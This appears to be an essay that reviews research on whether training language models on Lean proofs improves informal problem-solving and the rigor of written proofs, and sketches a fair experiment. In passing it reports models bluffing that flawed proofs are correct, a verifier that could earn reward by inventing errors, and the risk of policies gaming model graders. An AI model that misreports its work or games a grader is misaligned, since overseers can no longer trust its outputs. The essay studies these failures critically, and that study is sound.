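Lean forces a writer to state every assumption. Suppose a solution goes from x² = 3x straight to x = 3. Lean accepts that step only with an extra hypothesis:

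```lean
theorem cancel (x : ℝ) (hx : x ≠ 0) (h : x * x = 3 * x) : x = 3 :=
  mul_right_cancel₀ hx h
```

Without `hx` the theorem is false, because x could be 0. A model that has supplied such hypotheses thousands of times might also learn to check for division by zero when it writes prose. Lean also identifies the line that failed, while a comparison with the right answer shows only that something went wrong.

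On the other hand, Lean's tactics can do the mathematics for the model. *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* (Liang, Song et al., 2025) discusses a problem about three consecutive positive integers whose product is 8 times their sum. If the middle number is n, the product is n(n² − 1) and the sum is 3n, so n² − 1 = 24 and n = 5. The prover Kimina instead showed that the smallest number is at most 6 and used `omega` to test every case. That proof is valid, but a model answering in prose can't call `omega`.

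Liang and colleagues give a harder example from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for all functions f on the integers such that f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). Setting a = 0 gives f(f(x)) = 2f(x) + f(0), and setting b = 0 then gives f(2x) = 2f(x) − f(0). Substituting both into the original equation gives f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) − f(0), which means that f is linear. Gemini 2.5 Pro found this route. In three sampled attempts, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 instead plugged many values into the equation and relied on tactics to combine the results. They argue that rewarding proofs that compile teaches this habit, though three attempts at one problem can't establish the cause.

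Informal and formal mathematics may also need partly different skills. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a report by Meituan's LongCat team, compares the prover of that name with Gemini 3 Pro on PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems in Lean. Gemini 3 Pro proved 1.2% of the problems with 32 attempts at each, while LongCat-Flash-Prover proved 28.9%. Part of that gap was probably due to Gemini's unfamiliarity with Lean, since newer general-purpose models write it much better. GPT-6 Astra, for example, produced correct Lean proofs in the examples that Bastounis and colleagues published.

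Several experiments test whether prose helps models write Lean proofs, but not whether Lean helps with prose, and their results conflict. In *MathCoPilot* (2026), three models wrote complete Lean proofs in 20 of 63 cases when they first wrote a proof in prose, compared with 10 of 63 when they didn't. Yu and colleagues found that the provers they tested did worse when given a written solution, and suggest that a prose outline leaves out parameters and case distinctions that Lean's tactics need.

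### Informal scores after Lean training

The LongCat team also tested its prover on informal benchmarks, comparing it with LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, the team's general reasoning model. The first five rows cover mathematics competitions or olympiad-style problems, and the last three cover graduate-level science and programming.

| Benchmark | General model | Prover | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
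| AIME 2025 | 99.6 | 97.7 | −1.9 |
| HMMT 2025 | 93.4 | 90.8 | −2.6 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 78.6 | 77.3 | −1.3 |
| AMO-Bench, English | 61.6 | 62.2 | +0.6 |
| AMO-Bench, Chinese | 56.8 | 57.3 | +0.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 80.5 | 79.2 | −1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 82.8 | 81.8 | −1.0 |
| OJBench | 42.2 | 41.8 | −0.4 |

The team concludes that formal training somewhat reduces informal ability and calls the loss acceptable. The loss is small. The average over the five mathematics rows falls from 78.0 to 77.1. On AIME, the number of wrong answers rises from about 2 to about 11 out of 480 (16 runs on each of 30 problems), and a single problem that the prover often gets wrong could account for the increase. The report's introduction claims a significant leap over the earlier models in informal reasoning, but this table doesn't support that claim.

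The prover started from an early version of the general model, and the two then went through different training, so these scores don't compare one model before and after formal training. The prover's training included a large amount of general data, some of it from the general model's own training set, to preserve its informal skills. The general model had also learned some formal reasoning, although not during its reinforcement learning. The table therefore compares a model that had a lot of Lean training with one that had less. It shows that a prover can keep nearly all of its informal ability if its training still includes general data, but gives no sign that Lean improved that ability.

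Liang and colleagues come closer to a before-and-after test by comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, a Lean prover trained from it. With a suitable prompt, the prover still answered questions in prose. The AIME columns show the share of the 2024 problems that each model solved in at least one attempt.

| Model | MATH, 1 attempt | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 4 | AIME, 8 | AIME, 16 |
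|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Lean training | 83.6% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| After Lean training | 78.7% | 11.0% | 24.1% | 32.0% | 40.9% |

Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to reinforcement learning that rewards only whether the Lean proof succeeds. The drop is plausible, particularly on MATH, which has far more problems than AIME's 30, but its cause is less clear. The word "Distill" in the prover's name suggests that it learned by imitating a larger prover, so it may never have received a Lean reward itself. The AIME scores may not be fully comparable either. Liang and colleagues probably calculated them differently for the two models, because only the original model's scores all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30.

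A drop like this doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost the ability. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied Goedel-Prover-V2, a version of the general model Qwen3-32B trained on about 1.8 million formal examples. On a standard test of calling external tools, Qwen3-32B scored 89.4% and the prover 4.6%. Chung and colleagues then fine-tuned the prover on 100 examples in which a model searches Mathlib and uses what it finds in a Lean proof. The prover's score on the tool-calling test rose to 83.8%, although none of the examples involved general-purpose tools. With 32 attempts per problem, its success rate rose from 21.5% to 25.8% on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate theorems, and fell from 84.0% to 82.0% on miniF2F.

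Chung and colleagues didn't measure informal mathematics, so it is unknown whether a prover would recover its informal skill as easily. If it did, the drop that Liang and colleagues measured would mostly reflect a change of habit. That would remove an objection to the claim that Lean proofs improve informal problem-solving, but it wouldn't be evidence for the claim. No published before-and-after comparison appears to show a gain.

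### Mixing Lean with prose and Python

*Chain-of-Reasoning* (2025), from Tsinghua University and Microsoft, reports large gains from a mixture that includes Lean. It trains a model to work on the same problem in prose, in Lean and in Python, and then to write a summary with the final answer. Training has three stages, all of them supervised, so the model imitates solutions and receives no reward from Lean:

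1. The model learns from solutions written in prose.
2. It learns from solutions that combine prose and Python.
3. It learns from 167,412 solutions to 82,770 problems that combine prose, Python and Lean. GPT-4o wrote the missing parts. When Lean rejected a proof, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 revised it up to 64 times.

The main model started from DeepSeekMath-Base 7B, and training raised its score from 11.8% to 66.7% on MATH and from 22.2% to 88.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Much of this gain has nothing to do with Lean, because the starting model had not yet learned to answer questions in the expected form. This is clearer in the paper's figures for Llama 3.1 8B, whose MATH score rose from 4.2% to 52.1% after the prose stage and to 58.2% by the end. The Python and Lean stages together added 6.1 points on MATH and 16.8 on GSM8K.

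Even those gains can't be credited to Lean, because the third stage added many new solutions along with the new language. In an ablation meant to separate these effects, DeepSeekMath-Base scored 27.8% on MATH after fine-tuning on 10,000 prose examples and 37.6% after fine-tuning on 10,000 Python examples, against 66.7% with all three kinds of data combined. The paper describes the amount of training data as equal, but the combined model probably had much more training than the others. Its scores match the main model's exactly on all five benchmarks, and the main model had gone through all three stages with far more data.

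Another ablation changed the order in which the finished model works. It scored 66.7% on MATH when it wrote Lean before Python and 49.9% when it wrote Python first. *Chain-of-Reasoning* suggests that the Lean part breaks the problem into manageable steps for Python. It also offers a simpler explanation, that the answer is easier to use when the Python result comes immediately before the summary. The model writes Lean in both cases, so the 16.8-point difference doesn't measure what Lean contributes. To isolate that, one would train a model on only the prose and Python parts of the same solutions, which none of the paper's four ablations does.

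The paper's method also raised the MATH score of the base version of Qwen2.5-Math 7B from 51.8% to 64.7%. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scores 83.6% in the same paper. That version surely had much more training, so the comparison isn't a fair test of Lean. But it does show that a gain over an untuned base model is weak evidence that Lean helps, since ordinary training can produce a much larger gain.

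### Rewarding prose with Lean's verdict

The second claim has better support. Training with JURY-RL raised informal scores about as much as training with known answers did, but the policy never saw any Lean. The gains therefore don't show that formal mathematics taught the model more than correct answers would have.

Results could differ when the model has to write its steps in a form that Lean can check. On PRoSFI's logic puzzles, a model trained with that requirement gave slightly more correct answers than one rewarded for answers alone. No comparable experiment appears to exist for ordinary mathematics, where the model would have to formalize the problem itself.

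### Formal material at test time

The third claim doesn't involve training at all. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Reason Formally*, describe their goal as extending a model with "post-training methods", but their experiments connect existing models and change only what those models receive as input. The pipeline has four steps:

1. Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, turns the question into a claim that an answer exists. "Find the smallest positive C for which this inequality holds" becomes "prove that there is a smallest positive C for which this inequality holds."
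2. Kimina's autoformalizer translates that claim into Lean.
3. A 7-billion-parameter Kimina prover receives the original question together with the Lean statement. It reasons at length and then writes a Lean proof.
4. Qwen3-8B reads the prover's reasoning and extracts an answer to the question.

The first step avoids having to guess an answer before there is anything to prove, but it also means that Lean never checks the answer. One could prove that a smallest C exists without finding its value.

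Wang and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of 16 attempts gave the right answer. Qwen3-8B alone solved 85.2% of 500 MATH problems, and the pipeline solved 89.8%. On 83 AMC problems, Qwen3-8B solved 79.5% and the pipeline solved 84.3%, a difference of four problems. The subject with the largest gain was geometry, where Qwen3-8B solved 27 of 41 problems and the pipeline solved 33. Wang and colleagues attribute this gain to the analytic geometry in the prover's formal training.

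The formal statement may contribute very little to these gains. Wang and colleagues noticed that the prover usually answers the prose question first, even when the Lean statement doesn't match it. Their own example seems to be such a case. The question asks for the smallest C such that multiplying any vector in the plane by a certain matrix makes it at most C times as long, and the answer is 4. The Lean statement writes the product as a pair of real numbers, and Mathlib measures the size of such a pair by its larger entry, not by its length. The smallest C in the Lean statement is therefore √13, or about 3.61, but the prover still answered 4.

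If the Lean statement isn't responsible, the gain may come from the prover's training or simply from using a second model. When at least one of 16 attempts has to be right, two models that make different mistakes have an advantage over one. Without the specialized prover, the pipeline still scored 88.3% on MATH, keeping about two thirds of its gain over the baseline, but on AMC it kept only one of the four problems it had gained. A more informative control would replace the prover with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, since the Kimina prover that Liang and colleagues tested started from that model and did worse on informal problems than the original.

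The pipeline also had more computation. Each query could produce at most 8,192 tokens, and the baseline had one query per attempt while the pipeline had several, including a final one in which Qwen3-8B could check the answer. The limit seems to have hurt the baseline. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems that only the pipeline had solved, and it solved none. They take this as evidence that the prover has abilities that the general model lacks, but they also report that Qwen3-8B typically got stuck reconsidering its own reasoning and gave no valid answer. More attempts do not help a model that runs out of tokens, so the test needed a higher token limit.

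Formal systems have a better record when they check candidate answers. Systems that use Isabelle or Lean to choose among several solutions usually gain a few percentage points or less, but in those cases the proof assistant's verdict does affect the answer.

### How much do the comparisons prove?

Jiang and colleagues warn that comparisons between generations of models must account for differences in training data, prompting, tools, test contamination and test-time computation. Each of the studies above changes at least one of these along with the formal material.

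The measured effect of formal training depends heavily on the starting model. A base model that can't yet answer questions will improve with almost any training, as in *Chain-of-Reasoning*. Even a trained model can improve for reasons unrelated to what it is supposed to learn, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did with random rewards. A very strong model can have little room to improve. LongCat's general model already scored 99.6% on AIME 2025, so that benchmark could show a loss from formal training but hardly a gain.

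The second difficulty is that adding formal data, or substituting it for other data, changes the amount of practice a model gets. A fair test would give two copies of one model the same amount of training, one on Lean proofs and the other on informal solutions, and measure both on informal mathematics before and after. No such comparison at equal compute appears to have been published.

Contamination could affect results in either direction. MATH and GSM8K have been public since 2021, so models may have seen their problems before any formal training began. *Chain-of-Reasoning* removed training problems that resembled test problems, but it measured resemblance by counting the character changes needed to turn one text into the other, so a reworded copy can pass the filter. A model that has memorized some answers could also score lower after long Lean training because it has forgotten them,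 even if it reasons as well as before.

Given these problems, the evidence that training on Lean proofs improves informal problem-solving is very weak. The two direct comparisons show small to moderate losses, and the gains in *Chain-of-Reasoning* have other likely causes. There is moderately good evidence for the limited claim that Lean's verdict can stand in for an answer key as a training reward. At test time, there is reasonable evidence that checking answers formally helps a little, and almost none that including a formal statement in the prompt helps a model reason.

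## Do Lean-based rewards make written proofs more rigorous?

A proof is rigorous if each step follows from earlier ones, the argument covers every case, and the writer doesn't pass off as obvious a claim that needs a proof. People who grade proofs look for these qualities, but an answer check doesn't test for them, so a model can get more answers right while its written proofs stay as loose as before.

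Suppose the task is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. One writer computes 2, 6 and 12 for n = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that the pattern continues. Another factors the expression as n(n + 1) and notes that one of two consecutive numbers is even. Both conclusions are true, but only the second argument is a proof. Even that proof omits some detail, so graders need a rule for which omissions to allow.

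### How people grade a written proof

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, wrote such rules for 13 judges, all of whom had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of selection for it. The judges marked 5,062 proofs by six language models as correct or incorrect. A proof counts as correct if it would earn at least 5 of the 7 points in olympiad grading. It can contain a small computational slip, miss an edge case that is easy to settle, or skip a step that follows without much work. It counts as incorrect if it does any of the following:

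- calls a step trivial when the reason isn't immediately obvious
- omits heavy algebra, even if it outlines the method
- generalizes from a pattern without proving it
- cites a theorem that a judge can't quickly find online.

The models were told not to skip steps, so when a model called a step trivial, the judges assumed it couldn't derive that step. Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If their errors are independent, this implies that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time.

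Dekoninck and colleagues took 112 competition problems with short answers and had the judges grade the reasoning in only the solutions that reached the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar accuracy on the answers, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini lost only 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. The paper reports that only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. It is unclear whether that percentage covers all the problems or only those o3 answered correctly, but either way, roughly 60–70% of its correct answers came with a valid proof.

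Models admitted that they couldn't solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and o3 wrote all but five of those. In one geometry problem, Grok 3 Mini considered an equilateral triangle and a few specific examples, blamed the numerical mismatches on rounding, and declared the result true for every acute triangle.

Models with similar scores on final answers can also differ in how well they write proofs. *QED-Nano* compares its 4-billion-parameter proof writer with Qwen3-30B, a larger general reasoning model. On olympiad problems with short answers, they scored 67.5% and 67.0%, respectively. On two sets of proof problems, QED-Nano scored 40.0% and 44.9%, while Qwen3-30B scored 27.6% and 26.1%.

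The six models in the Open Proof Corpus date from the first half of 2025, and newer systems write much better proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model. Official graders gave it 30 of 42 points at IMO 2026, one more than the gold-medal threshold. This is strong evidence that the system can write rigorous proofs, but it doesn't show how often newer models still reach the right answer with a faulty proof.

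### Lean's standard and the graders' standard

A Lean check would treat many of these proofs differently from a human judge, even with a faithful translation. The table follows from the judges' rules and how Lean works, and assumes the theorem is true.

| Written proof | Judges' rules | Lean check of a faithful translation |
|---|---|---|
| Small slip in arithmetic, easy to fix | correct | refused |
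| Easy edge case left out | correct | refused, unless a tactic closes the case |
| Heavy algebra omitted, method outlined | incorrect | accepted, if a tactic such as `ring` can do the algebra |
| General claim based on a few examples | incorrect | refused |
| Key step cites a theorem that doesn't exist | incorrect | refused |

The Lean check is therefore stricter than a judge about small mistakes but more lenient about omitted calculation. A policy trained on it could learn to skip algebra that Lean's tactics can do, which the judges would mark down. If errors are silently repaired, Lean could accept all five.

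### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained a policy with a Lean-derived reward and then had people grade its written proofs without knowing which model wrote them. Kim and Yun's models write Lean, not prose, and Chen and colleagues scored JURY-RL mainly on final answers. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* used a language model for nearly all the grading in its logic-puzzle experiments.

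### Training with graders that read the proof

The main alternative to Lean is a language model that reads the written proof and scores it. Dekoninck and colleagues' results suggest this can work, since GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of proofs, close to the rate at which two people agreed. But models were often worse at judging their own proofs. As a judge, o3 was right about 76.9% of its own proofs, compared with 85–88% of those by three other models, so a grader that resembles the policy may miss the policy's mistakes.

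*DeepSeekMath-V2* trains its own proof grader, called a verifier. Mathematicians first scored a sample of model-written proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to predict these scores. But it could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while reporting made-up errors, so the researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported errors were real.

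The policy then writes a proof and an assessment of that proof. If the output follows the required format, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score that the policy gave itself, and m is the meta-verifier's score for the assessment. A fatally flawed proof receives a reward of 0.24 if the policy accurately reports the flaw and 0 if it claims the proof is perfect. This reward discourages the bluffing that Dekoninck and colleagues found, whereas a Lean check gives no reward for admitting a gap.

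Mathematicians graded the resulting model's competition proofs, crediting it with five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a US undergraduate competition. The model used a great deal of computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 assessments of each proof. On 91 other problems, it outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the grader was its own verifier, which it had been trained to satisfy.

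*QED-Nano* uses a separate marking scheme for each problem. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the schemes, which award up to 7 points and list results that earn partial credit and claims that earn none. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, applied them during training, with instructions to give credit only for claims that the proof justifies. The policy was first trained to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then trained with GRPO on the smaller model's scores.

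| Average score (%) | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |

Imitation accounts for nearly all of the gain on IMO-ProofBench. Reinforcement learning added almost 12 points on ProofBench and 10 on short answers, although the training didn't reward answers alone. Gemini 3 Pro graded both proof benchmarks and wrote the training schemes, so some of the improvement could come from learning to write proofs that Gemini grades highly.

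An experienced evaluator on the QED-Nano team therefore reviewed a sample of the proofs. The evaluator agreed with Gemini on most problems, found it occasionally too generous, and saw no clear evidence of reward hacking. The one large disagreement was over a long calculation that contained an algebraic error. The evaluator also found that the starting model's proofs often had obvious flaws, such as circular reasoning and unjustified simplifications, and attributed these flaws to the model's training on final answers. This is one person's reading of a small sample, but it gives some reason to think the gains are real.

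Moshkov and colleagues used a reward similar to DeepSeekMath-V2's, but without the self-assessment part. They trained on 9,597 problems and used no formal prover at any stage. On 30 development problems, replacing the original model with the trained one throughout their search procedure raised the total score from 162 to 180 out of 210. The judges were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

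The official grading at IMO 2026 also showed that model graders had overscored the submission. The system's internal verifiers and the three outside models both gave it about 32 points, two above the official score. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that model-based verifiers probably share a blind spot.

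Such a mistake can be serious. On one of their development problems, 25 proofs passed by receiving full marks in all 16 assessments by two versions of the model. The outside models gave one of these proofs a score of 0, because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument and a counterexample refutes the optimum it claims. A third version of the model had also given this proof full marks in eight more assessments. Requiring full marks in all 16 assessments rejected 81.3% of the proofs that the outside models considered correct.

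Rewards from learned graders or Lean also can't help if every proof in the group fails. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by repairing failed reasoning before training. When a model gets stuck, another model with access to a reference solution cuts the text back to the last useful step and inserts a hint. A smaller model then learns by imitating the repaired solutions. Its proofs averaged 1.15 out of 7, compared with 0.97 when it imitated unrepaired solutions. Language models graded the proofs under a protocol that the researchers had checked against human grades.

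Repair is useful here because the model imitates the corrected text, whereas silent repair in a Lean pipeline rewards the flawed one.

### Could Lean still push proofs toward rigor?

The argument that Lean-based rewards don't make written proofs more rigorous is simplest for rewards that check only the answer, since they ignore the quality of a solution's reasoning. Careful reasoning reaches the right answer more often, so these rewards favor it indirectly, but the advantage shrinks as the policy improves. If careful solutions are right 70% of the time and careless ones 50%, the careful ones earn the reward 1.4 times as often. At 98% and 95%, the ratio is 1.03.

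Demanding more rigor can also make a model's final answers less accurate. *QED-Nano* describes a search procedure that rejects solutions with gaps and asks for more rigorous replacements. This procedure lowered the QED-Nano model's score on short answers from 66.3% to 58.3%, because some of the rejected solutions had reached the right answer by a reasonable shortcut. But it raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 61.5% to 69.8%, so the loss of accuracy isn't inevitable.

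Checking the whole proof should in principle encourage more rigorous writing, but silently repairing gaps in the proof weakens that incentive. Better provers would make this worse if they also get better at completing vague arguments.

Checking each step using only the facts it cites more plausibly rewards rigor, and this approach has worked on logic puzzles. In ordinary mathematics, the policy could still pass the check by writing steps that a tactic can prove but a reader can't follow.

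A verifier trained on Lean's labels could penalize a missing justification directly, but the one in *LeanPRM* picked a correct proof out of 16 only 3.5 percentage points more often than chance. Human labels are a practical alternative. Dekoninck and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on 1,733 human-graded proofs, which raised its accuracy on new proofs from 70.7% to 83.8%. Its accuracy rose only about 3 points on undergraduate problems, which were almost absent from its training data.

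The best argument for Lean may be that its errors differ from those of a learned grader. For example, a faithful Lean statement of the refuted optimum would be false, so no prover could have proved it, however convincing the prose looked. A reward could therefore require a learned grader to approve the reasoning and Lean to confirm the answer. None of the three proof-writing projects tried this. The combination would still reject some correct answers that Lean fails to confirm, and it would add little on problems that ask for a proof of a known true statement.

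### An experiment that would answer the question

A fair test would train copies of one model on the same problems, with the same number of solutions and updates, and change only the reward:

- a stored correct answer
- an answer that Lean has verified, as in JURY-RL
- a Lean check of the translated whole proof
- a Lean check of each step, with only the hypotheses that the step uses
- a verifier trained on Lean's labels
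- a learned grader with a marking scheme for each problem.

Every training problem needs a short answer so that all six rewards apply. It also needs a Lean statement that a person has checked, so that a mistranslated theorem doesn't distort the result. Each reward needs at least three training runs, because final scores can differ by several points between runs with the same reward. The Lean rewards will take more computation, so the researchers should report the computation used alongside the scores.

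People with olympiad experience would then grade proofs from the six trained models and the starting model, without knowing which model wrote them. If 40% of one model's proofs are sound and 50% of another's are, about 400 proofs from each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming one proof per problem and ignoring differences between runs. With two judges per proof, the seven models' 2,800 proofs would need 5,600 gradings. The Open Proof Corpus needed about as many, and its 13 judges took four weeks. The problems should be new and moderately difficult. Mahdavi and colleagues' small models averaged only about 1 point out of 7 on olympiad problems, and scores that low would leave little room to tell the rewards apart.

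Length and style could mislead the judges. *QED-Nano*'s evaluator noted that the concise proofs of a rival model, Nomos-1, made hidden mistakes harder to detect, while imitation training made QED-Nano's outputs extremely long. All the models should have the same prompt and the same length limit for the final proof, and the analysis should compare proofs of similar length. A program can strip out headings and other formatting, but a language model shouldn't rewrite the proofs in a uniform style, because it might correct their mistakes.

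The researchers can also plant errors in some correct proofs of each style by changing a number. If judges find 90% of the planted errors in explicit proofs but only 60% in terse ones, the raw grades overrate the terse model, and the researchers can adjust for this.

The main result would be the share of proofs that the judges accept. The experiment should also report how many correct answers come with a sound proof. This comparison should use only problems that every model answered correctly, because otherwise a stronger model would be judged on harder problems. Proofs in which the model acknowledges a gap should have their own category.

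If the stored-answer and Lean-verified rewards produce equally rigorous proofs and the step check does better than both, the gain comes from checking the reasoning. If the whole-proof check does no better than the answer checks, silent repair is the likely reason. A language model should also grade the same proofs. If its grades show a large gain for the learned-grader reward and the human judges' grades don't, the policy has learned to score well with model graders without writing more rigorous proofs.
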